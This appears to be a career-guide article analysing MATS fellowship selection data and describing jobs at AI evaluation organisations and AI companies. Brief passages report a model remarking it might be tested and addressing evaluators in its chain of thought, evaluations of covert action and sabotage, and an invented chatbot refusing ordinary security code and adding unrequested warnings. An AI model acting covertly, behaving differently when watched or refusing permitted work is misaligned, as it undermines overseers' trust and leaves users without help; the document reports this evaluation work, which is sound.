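The analysis names no author, and its written summaries sometimes contradict its tables, which are safer to rely on. What MATS has published elsewhere fits the tables fairly well. Its *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows, and *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,454 completed applications for that cohort, so 6.7% of applications led to a fellowship. Ryan Kidd, who co-founded MATS and now runs it, had already put the figure at about 7%. MATS's page for summer 2026 confirms the cohort's size and the several stages of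 selection, but not the number of applicants.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

Applicants first described their background, chose one or more tracks and ranked a set of AI risks. A language model screened out anyone who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then graded the rest against written rubrics, and the highest scorers could apply to individual streams. Mentors set work tests or held interviews, then ranked the applicants they wanted.

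*How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the language-model screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a work test, interview or other interest from a stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
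| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The other 63 people whom streams ranked went on a waiting list. The written summaries say that about 600 people reached the streams. That figure probably refers to the Empirical track alone, for which the table shows 638. *Stream–applicant matching* reports 1,059 people at the same stage and doesn't explain the difference. It also reports that 108 people accepted their offers, 40 of them from the stream they had ranked first.

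The scoring stage removed 1,187 people, more than any other stage. Language models did the grading, and they may not judge research well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. Grading a CV against a rubric is probably easier than comparing proposals, but research skill makes up half of the MATS score.

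The language model also advised each stream on its applicants. According to *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, it had recommended 97.7% of the applicants whom streams went on to rank. But it recommended advancing the applicant in 91% of all cases, so the same number of recommendations made at random would have included about 91% of the ranked applicants.

MATS forbids applicants to write any part of an application with a language model unless a form or test allows it, and may disqualify those who do. In summer 2026, 393 people took its test of research taste, and MATS flagged 24 of them for cheating with AI. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* shows that the flagged applicants' average score matched that of the top grade, but that streams ranked only three of them.

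The Compute Infrastructure track, which infrastructure engineers might expect to be their best chance, produced six offers from 277 applicants (2%), compared with 107 from 1,683 (6%) on the Empirical track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the groups overlap. According to the written summary, Compute Infrastructure had higher pass rates at most stages, but in the table it has the lowest rate of any track for both reaching the streams and getting an offer.

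A low score didn't always end an application. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, runs his own selection. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* found 23 of his trainees among the summer applicants. Fourteen had failed the scoring stage, but streams still ranked eight of them.

### The acceptance rate since 2022

MATS first took open applications in summer 2022 and accepted 33% of applicants. That cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. In a later, undated comment, Kidd gave an acceptance rate of about 15%. For summer 2025, he said MATS accepted 4.3% of those who began an application and about 7% of those who completed every stage.

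The 5.7% for summer 2026 is based on 2,203 completed applications, so the fair comparison is with the 7%, and it doesn't mean that MATS became easier to get into. Completed applications rose by about half in a year, while places rose by less. MATS tells applicants that it selects about 4–7%.

Applicants' chances vary widely around the average. In *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-timers. According to the summary, the streams themselves saw little difference between the two groups, but among Empirical applicants who reached the streams, 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers were ranked. People who came close the first time are presumably more likely to try again, so the figures don't show that reapplying helps. Even so, they show that a rejection is a poor reason to give up, and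 Kidd describes many rejected applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers.

### The score

For the Empirical track, MATS combined its grades like this:

score = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. MATS graded on a scale from 0 to 4, but the effect is easier to see out of 100.

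In an invented example, one applicant is a backend engineer who scores 50 for machine-learning engineering, 90 for software and 60 for mathematics. The other is a doctoral student who scores 70, 50 and 70 in the same areas. Both get 64 for technical execution and 70 for soft skills. For research skills, the engineer gets 50, from work far from AI safety, and the student gets 80, from work directly on it.

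engineer = 0.50 × (50 × 0.60) + 0.35 × 64 + 0.15 × 70 = 15.0 + 22.4 + 10.5 = 47.9

student = 0.50 × (80 × 1.0) + 0.35 × 64 + 0.15 × 70 = 40.0 + 22.4 + 10.5 = 72.9

The engineer is 25 points behind, and ten more points of software skill would close only about one point of that gap (0.35 × 0.30 × 10). If the same research experience counted as directly relevant, the engineer would gain ten points. Under this formula, a small safety experiment is a better use of a free month than coding practice.

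People chose these weights by judgment. *Are the composite weights right?* worked backwards to find the weights that would best have predicted which applicants the streams ranked:

| Component | MATS's weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, after relevance | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.175 | 0 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.23 |
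| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The zero weight on machine-learning engineering is surprising, but it doesn't mean that mentors are indifferent to that skill. The fit used data on 480 people, of whom streams ranked 65. People who are good at one technical skill also tend to be good at the others, which makes it hard to separate the skills' effects. The fitted weights also predicted only slightly better than MATS's own.

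The usual measure for this kind of prediction is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom streams ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant they didn't, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. According to *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the score's AUC was 0.82 for all Empirical applicants but 0.68 among those who reached the streams. The 0.82 overstates how well the score predicts rankings, because most people with low scores never reached a mentor who could have ranked them.

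The worst contradiction between text and table is in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, which splits 575 Empirical applicants who reached the streams into ten groups by score. In the table, streams ranked 19% of the lowest group and 30% of the third lowest, and a cut-off at the 40th percentile would have removed 33 of the 130 people whom streams ranked. Yet the written conclusion is that streams essentially never rank people in the bottom groups, and that a cut-off at the 30th or 40th percentile would lose nobody with a real chance.

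Some of those 33 probably came in by side routes such as Nanda's, so the score may work better for ordinary applicants than the table suggests. But anyone who based the next selection on the summary would have rejected a quarter of the people mentors wanted.

### The coding test

Until summer 2026, MATS gave applicants a standard coding test made by CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the test results with who got in and with how mentors later rated those fellows. Mentors rated them on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

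| Cohort | Applicants tested | AUC for admission | Fellows rated | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that mentors' ratings put fellows in exactly the same order as the test, and 0 would mean no relationship. Test scores therefore predicted admission fairly well but didn't predict how mentors rated fellows. The link with admission is partly circular, because reviewers could see the scores. The analysis treats the lack of a link with mentors' ratings as strong evidence for dropping the test.

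The finding is weaker than it looks, because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted. Applicants with poor coding scores got in only if they had some other strength, and that strength may have made them good fellows.

Suppose there are nine applicants, one for each combination of a coding score of 1, 2 or 3 and a research score of 1, 2 or 3. Performance in the fellowship equals the coding score plus twice the research score. The programme admits the six people whose two scores add up to at least 4.

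| Coding score | Average performance, all applicants | Research scores of those admitted | Average performance, those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 1, 2 and 3 | 7 |

Across all nine applicants, each extra point on the coding test improves performance by one point. Among the six who got in, the correlation between coding score and performance is zero. Someone who saw only the fellows' results would conclude that the test was useless and might abolish it, even though it was working as intended.

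The samples, of 57 to 71 fellows, are also small enough that chance alone can easily move a correlation by 0.2 in either direction. Averaged over the three cohorts, the correlation is about −0.09, give or take 0.14. That is fairly good evidence that, among people MATS already wants, a higher coding score doesn't identify better fellows. It provides very little evidence about how the rejected applicants would have done, or whether MATS could safely admit people who can't code.

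MATS kept a coding test in autumn 2026 but changed what it measured. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a 90-minute exercise in writing evaluations of a language model's output. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the range, but got in.

### How much an application reveals

The rest of the application doesn't predict mentors' ratings very well either. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined coding scores, education, background and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' grades. Together they explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. (The text gives the figure as under 25% throughout, which the table contradicts.)

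Even these percentages are probably too high. A regression with about nine predictors and 55 to 67 people will appear to explain around 15% of the variation even if none of the predictors is useful. Most of the differences in how mentors rate fellows therefore seem to come from things the application doesn't capture, such as the project, the match with the mentor and luck. The ratings also don't separate the four qualities well, since mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks on all of them.

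MATS had one independent check on its new score. A joint stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI gave applicants a five-hour research-engineering task that MATS had not designed. Among the 87 people who finished it, *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between task results and the MATS score, though the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26. The software-engineering grade had a slightly higher correlation with task results, at 0.15. But these 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection, so this check has the same weakness as the coding-test finding.

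Other selective programmes have also had trouble predicting how applicants will do. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that applicants' metrics did not predict who would drop out of American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors as researchers.

The test of research taste may add information to the main score. Applicants read about a fictional research problem, propose hypotheses and decide what to check next. Streams ranked 47% of applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom one. The test results had almost no correlation with the main score, so the test measures something different. But the rankings only show that mentors like people who do well on it. The analysis dates from before the summer fellows started, so it has no ratings of anyone chosen with the new score or the new test.

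### References from safety organisations

A referee's employer is one of the stronger signals in the data. In *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. Academic referees in AI or machine learning were the next best, at 11.3% against 7.1%. People with a referee from an industry other than AI did worst, at 4.4% against 9.2%. (The summary also calls government referees a disadvantage, but in the table they are a modest advantage.)

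This is discouraging for an engineer whose references all come from a bank, but the reference itself may not have made the difference. Someone with a referee at a safety organisation has usually worked on safety already, which would also make them a more relevant candidate and give them more to write about.

The later ratings suggest the same. In cohort 9, according to *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, fellows with a referee from the field averaged 7.65 and the others 7.31. Once the analysis accounted for reviewers' grades, having such a referee did not help predict the ratings. The comparison covers only 59 people, but it suggests that a referee from the field is mostly a sign of experience that a good reviewer would notice anyway. The practical way for an outsider to get one is to do a project with someone in the field, for instance through SPAR, which MATS recommends.

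### Streams that want different people

A single score hides differences between research areas. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each skill raised an applicant's odds of being ranked, with the other skills held constant. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between a typical applicant and one who is better than five in six.

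For interpretability streams, an increase of that size in mathematical skill roughly tripled the odds, and the same increase in research skill more than doubled them. Software engineering hardly mattered. For streams on AI control and oversight, software engineering and soft skills each raised the odds by about 60%. Mathematics had a small positive effect in the table, although it is described in the written summary as counting strongly against applicants. Streams that test for dangerous capabilities had no strong preference for any technical skill.

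A software engineer without much mathematics therefore has a better chance with a control stream than with an interpretability one. The estimates are rough, since each group of streams ranked only 41 to 60 people. There is even less data for security engineers, because the analysis covers only two security streams, which ranked four of 142 applicants.

The evidence doesn't support the claims made about individual mentors. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports that the correlation between MATS's score and a stream's own ranking runs from −0.60 to +0.88 across 25 streams, and concludes that some streams follow the score closely while others rank on something else. But most of these streams ranked fewer than ten people, and random orderings of groups that small would produce almost exactly the same spread.

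Applying to more streams takes a lot of time. The autumn 2026 applicant applied to nine, wrote about 4,500 words in 20 to 25 hours, and got one offer, from OpenAI's stream. The whole process took 35 to 40 hours, and they now recommend applying to three to five streams. Their CV showed no machine-learning experience, but they had three research papers, two of them in mathematics, and a software internship at a well-known company. This fits the formula, in which less relevant research has a lower weight but still counts. Astra and OpenAI's own fellowship had both rejected the same person, which illustrates how noisy these decisions are.

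### Credentials and concern about the risks

Some people who know MATS well think it now selects for the wrong thing. They argue that its prestige and pay attract applicants who mainly want a job in AI, and that its tests reward publications and machine-learning skill. One critic, who hires for an organisation in the field, claimed that half the fellows finish without being able to explain why AI might threaten human survival. A fellow who had attended an early cohort and a recent one partly agreed, but thought most fellows in the recent cohort were very concerned about this risk.

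As with ARENA, the critics mainly worry that graduates will take their skills to companies making models more capable. A training programme has little control over where its graduates go, so their motives matter more than those of an employee with a manager.

Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong, and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen over time. Most mentors now want people who can run experiments well, and many believe that strategy and research taste can be learned on the job. He regards this as a strength of the programme. MATS had tried workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy, but few fellows took much interest.

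The analysis gives each side some support. The critics are right that the formula has no term for concern about the risks, but MATS did measure something close to it. Applicants ordered AI risks by importance, and MATS scored how well their order matched its own. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the best-matching fifth and 3.8% of those in the worst-matching fifth. So applicants who shared MATS's view of the risks did better, though a careful applicant could learn the expected answer. The number of safety courses and programmes applicants had attended made almost no difference to whether streams ranked them.

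The coding-test data also weakly support the critics. Mentors rated fellows with higher coding scores somewhat lower on commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts. But this could easily result from how MATS selected fellows, since weak coders would have needed some other strength, such as obvious commitment, to get in.

In the analysis, mentors' average rating stayed a little above 7 out of 10 from cohort 6 to cohort 9, which doesn't match Kidd's claim that ratings have risen. He may have had earlier cohorts in mind. Mentors may also expect more as fellows improve, which would keep the average flat. The falling acceptance rate doesn't refute the critics either, because it would also fall if many more people applied just to get a prestigious line on their CV.

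MATS tells applicants that it wants people committed to reducing the risks, "not just a general career in AI". But mentors make the final choice, and a mentor with 12 weeks to finish a project has good reason to prefer the person who can run the experiments. Kidd thinks this preference may change as AI takes over more of the experimental work.

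## Jobs at evaluation organisations

Like most MATS mentors, evaluation organisations look for people who can run experiments well, but they offer salaried jobs. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership, and the UK AI Security Institute has over 100.

### What evaluation staff do

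Engineers build tasks for agents, such as repairing a fault in a machine, and write the instructions, container and scorer for each one. They then run many copies of an agent on each task. METR's systems run thousands of containers at once, which engineers have to keep reliable, affordable and isolated from other systems.

Then people have to work out what the agents did. According to METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, a job advertisement from late 2025, researchers read "lots of agent transcripts". They also review human work closely, including video recordings of programmers from a METR trial on productivity. A suite of 200 tasks with five runs each produces 1,000 transcripts, and at ten minutes each, one person would need more than four weeks to read them. Staff therefore build tools that find the transcripts most worth reading.

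Human baselines show how hard a task is. Staff recruit people with suitable skills, give them the same task and tools as the agent, and time them. METR uses these times to estimate an agent's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the agent completes half the time. It fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

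Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In a hypothetical case where h is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the agent would complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks.

Mistakes in the baselines distort the result. If the people were new to the software and took twice as long as an expert would, every t doubles, and so does h. The agent would appear to have an eight-hour horizon although nothing about it had changed. Leaving out people who give up can make the baselines too short. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and two others quit after six. Averaging only the successful attempts gives two hours, even though most of the people who tried the task failed.

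The work usually ends in a report. In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons), according to the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

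### METR's vacancies

METR (2025) divided its research into capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring. The capabilities researchers look for better predictors of abilities that could lead to a loss of control, and the monitoring researchers measure how well automated monitors watch an AI's behaviour. METR's early 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, lists three similar streams.

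By June 2026, however, METR was hiring mainly for its Evaluation Execution Stream, which turns evaluations into dependable systems, improves them and runs them on the latest models. For this stream, it wanted skills in research execution and software engineering much more than in research science (METR, 2026). The salary was $285,548 to $503,116, though exceptional researchers could earn much more.

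The advertisement doesn't require a degree, a set number of years' experience or a background in AI safety. But it describes someone who knows what makes frontier machine-learning research succeed or fail, leads large projects from idea to delivery and influences software practice across an organisation. A senior engineer from a bank might fit the last two parts of this description but not the first.

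METR's vacancy for a cloud infrastructure engineer, at $285,548 to $428,581, suits such a person better. The main job is to run Inspect and Hawk, METR's own platform built around it. The advertisement separates what is essential from what is merely welcome:

| Required | Welcome |
|---|---|
| At least eight years' professional work with cloud infrastructure | Experience supporting researchers and software engineers |
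| Expertise in Amazon's cloud services, including complex access permissions | Familiarity with AI safety |
| Python | Knowing more about language models than the average engineer |
| Defining infrastructure in code (Terraform, CDK or Pulumi) | Pulumi with Python in particular |
| Automated testing and deployment | Data engineering |
| Linux administration | Private networks, especially Tailscale |
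| Managing outside software services and identity systems | Security practice and compliance, Google Workspace and Okta |

The job requires eight years of cloud work, but knowledge of AI safety and language models is optional. It is therefore one of the most accessible jobs in the field for an experienced outsider, though almost no junior engineer qualifies. The list of welcome skills also includes "Hooli cloud provisioner". Hooli is a fictional company from a television comedy, so the entry is presumably a joke or a way to catch applicants who claim every skill on a list.

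Despite the high salary, the engineer also does routine IT work, which includes managing staff accounts, helping new employees get access to systems and being the first person colleagues contact for technical support.

METR's early engineers didn't all come from AI research either. According to METR, Ted Suzman, an early engineering lead, had built tools for political organising and an app that reached over 25 million users. Daniel Ziegler, the research lead at the time, had done six weeks of study that helped him get into OpenAI in 2018.

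### METR's hiring steps

METR's *Careers* lists five possible steps, though a candidate may not go through all of them:

1. A code screen.
2. One or more take-home work tests.
3. Technical interviews or assessments.
4. Behavioural interviews.
5. An in-person work trial, typically of about two days.

METR pays for work tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions, and reimburses travel and lodging. An employed engineer could take two days' holiday for the trial. METR's older form for general expressions of interest describes a trial of one to four weeks, which would be much harder to fit around a job.

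METR said in its early 2026 job advertisement that it evaluates candidates primarily through work tests. This should help engineers from other fields, who can show their ability without a reference from someone in AI safety. It helps less if the test assumes experience with agents or evaluations, so porting a benchmark or diagnosing a faulty one is sensible preparation.

METR's researchers work in the Berkeley office three to five days a week. METR can probably sponsor an H-1B visa for people without the right to work in the United States. The visa would be exempt from the annual cap, so they would avoid the lottery that most companies' applicants face.

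### The UK AI Security Institute

The institute recruits for particular teams, and its vacancies have closing dates. In 2026 these were:

- 7 June for UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, on the Model Transparency team.
- 21 June for UK AISI's *Research Engineer*, in Societal Impacts.
- 19 July for UK AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*.
- 30 September for UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, whose staff may be engineers or scientists.

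An infrastructure engineer and someone interested in how AI affects society would apply to different teams, and either might have to wait months for a suitable opening.

UK AISI's advertisement *Research Engineer, AISI* offered £85,000 to £135,000. Another of its advertisements, for people with a range of experience, offered £65,000 to £145,000 plus an employer pension contribution of 28.97%. Technical staff receive a civil-service base salary and a "technical talent allowance", so the base salary alone understates the offer. The top of each range is still below the bottom of METR's at any recent exchange rate.

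The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical roles have stricter civil-service nationality rules. But a visa doesn't settle the matter, because some jobs also require security vetting:

| Level | Usual UK residence needed |
|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorism Check | At least two recent years |
| Security Clearance | At least two recent years |
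| Developed Vetting | At least ten years |

UK AISI says vetting requirements vary by role and some roles need no vetting, though all recruits need a criminal-record check and basic personnel screening. At least one advertisement expressed a strong preference for people eligible for the Counter-Terrorism Check. A security engineer from Brazil could therefore get a visa for one job at the institute and be ineligible for another. Applicants may want to ask about vetting before spending a weekend on a work test.

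### Other evaluation employers

Apollo Research specialises in deception and sabotage by AI models. In October 2026 it tested whether Google's Gemini 4 Argon would act covertly, whether it could sabotage AI research, and whether people could learn its intentions from its chain of thought. According to Apollo Research, Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models but also remarked more often that it might be in a test. In one run it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo's staff therefore had to judge how much of the improvement was real, and Argon's remarks made them less confident in it.

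Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies AI behaviour such as manipulation and the actions of rogue agents. It also builds Docent, a tool for analysing what agents do, so web developers and data engineers have relevant skills, as do machine-learning researchers.

Goodfire is an interpretability company, so its work is further from ordinary infrastructure engineering than METR's.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart to the UK institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, so the center probably can't hire many of the foreign engineers METR could sponsor.

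### Working inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can cause serious harm inside the company developing it long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which a test of the model alone can't measure. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

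In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to place evaluators inside their organisations:

| Evaluator | Company | Staff and time | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Models, safety practices and risk management |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then its monitoring |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert their developers' control |
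| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Model internals during training |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls METR's access "employee-like". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

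OpenAI's terms are tighter. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read their chains of thought. They can also review some of OpenAI's evaluations and a large number of old transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

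According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

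### What embedding changes for staff

An embedded evaluator has to learn another organisation's code, training records and monitoring systems, often in a few weeks. They also have to find evidence for what they are told. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

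Suppose an engineer at OpenAI mentions to Apollo that a monitor was off for two days during a training run. Before publishing this, Apollo's staff would have to find the gap in the monitoring records, rule out harmless explanations such as missing logs, and show that the run continued during those two days. If they couldn't, and OpenAI refused to confirm the story, they could report the refusal and explain how it limited their conclusions. Someone who has investigated outages or security breaches would recognise most of this work.

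Evaluators need that sort of skill as well as access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Transluce's embedded staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on "cool off periods". An engineer who hopes to move later from an evaluator to an AI company should ask what those rules would prevent. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, which could matter to someone who has worked there.

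Publication can also take longer than at an ordinary research group. The principles OpenAI set out in September included time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Embedding may create many more jobs, some of them at companies with no history in AI safety. Anthropic has also chosen Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead work on testing models, their alignment and their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The announcement doesn't give a number of jobs, but consultancies routinely recruit from industry, so engineers could find this a more familiar way in than joining a small nonprofit in Berkeley.

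### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works at Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

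METR has a strong answer to concerns about its funding, since it takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier companies. It does use a significant amount of free model access from them, and could hardly do its job without it. METR also says it discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

METR has some record of challenging Anthropic too. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

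METR's October assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely. In the spring pilot with four companies, by contrast, METR said that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Evaluators with deeper access probably see more that a company wants to keep secret, so readers have to take more on trust and the evaluators' independence matters more.

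Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. The staffing problem remains, because six people are equivalent to almost a quarter of METR's listed technical staff, and METR also has work at OpenAI. The problem of authority remains too, since METR can criticise Anthropic in public but can't compel it to do anything.

Other evaluators have different conflicts of interest. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

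Concern about social ties between evaluators and AI companies gives engineers from other fields a modest advantage. Someone with no friends or former housemates at an AI company, and no shares in one, has fewer conflicts to disclose, so evaluators who want to look independent have good reason to hire more people like that. METR's advertisements don't mention a lack of such ties as a criterion.

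## Jobs inside AI companies

Evaluators can report a model's problems, but only people inside the company can change its training. MATS Research found that frontier companies divide this work between safety researchers, who test new ideas, and implementation engineers, who put the successful ones into products.

Some teams both do research and put the results into use. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that publishes its research and builds promising techniques into the models OpenAI releases. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* describes a new team that develops prototypes of defences, tests them on stored data and a small part of live traffic, and hands the ones that work to production teams.

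### Making a safer model without making a worse one

In an invented example, a company's chatbot gives harmful answers to 40 of 1,000 dangerous test requests. Researchers train it on several thousand examples of good refusals, and the number falls to 10. They could publish that result. An implementation engineer then runs the company's other tests, each with 1,000 items:

| Test | Current model | First attempt | Second attempt |
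|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to dangerous requests | 40 | 10 | 14 |
| Instructions followed exactly | 880 | 862 | 878 |
| Coding tasks solved | 720 | 700 | 717 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 910 | 909 | 911 |

The first attempt is safer but worse at coding and at following instructions. To find out why, the engineer compares it with the current model task by task. The new model fails 40 coding tasks that the current one solves, and solves 20 that the current one fails. In 25 of the 40, it refuses to work on ordinary code that stores passwords or scans a network. The instruction failures happen because the model sometimes adds a safety warning when users ask for an answer in a strict format that another program will read, which breaks the program.

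The engineer adds training examples in which the model helps with ordinary security code and keeps to the requested format. The retrained model recovers most of the lost performance but gives four more harmful answers than the first version, so someone has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

Coding is still down by three tasks. The second attempt fails 31 tasks that the current model solves and solves 28 that it fails, so the paired method for comparing models gives:

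SE = √(0.059 − 0.003²) / √1,000 ≈ 0.0077

95% interval = −0.003 ± 1.96 × 0.0077 ≈ −0.003 ± 0.015

The true change could be anything from a loss of 1.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Reporting "no significant drop" would be correct, but the company needs to know that any drop is small, and this test can't establish that. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 9,000 tasks. Small losses also add up. If ten teams each release a change that lowers the model's coding score by 0.3 points, the score falls by 3 points, and a test of this size would probably miss all ten changes.

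### Why implementation jobs go to insiders

People outside the company can't practise this work on the real system, and it requires senior engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop. MATS Research reports that companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for implementation jobs, because those engineers already know the systems and production standards.

Even a publicly advertised job can effectively exclude outsiders. The minimum qualifications for DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* (2026) include five years of software development and experience taking research through to deployment "in a frontier AI environment", which very few companies offer.

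An engineer might therefore join a non-safety team and plan to transfer later. The engineer would no longer be an outsider, but the transfer may never happen. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last major update August 2024) warns that pay packages often reward people for staying and that colleagues can gradually change a newcomer's views about the risks. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other jobs instead. It recommends avoiding most non-safety jobs because they mainly speed up the development of more powerful AI, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company.

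An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours defends taking a capabilities job in the hope of transferring to safety. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person working on capabilities adds only 1/6,000. Stephen McAleese estimates that 600 people work in technical safety, so one more person there adds 1/600. If equal percentage increases in the two kinds of work cancel out, and the engineer would spend equally long in each job, the capabilities job is worthwhile with a 10% chance of transferring.

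But most conference authors don't work on frontier models. If only 1,000 people were driving frontier progress, the engineer would need a 60% chance of transferring. Nobody knows how many people are driving it, or whether the percentages cancel out at all. 80,000 Hours is wary of this kind of argument because people can use it to justify harmful work.

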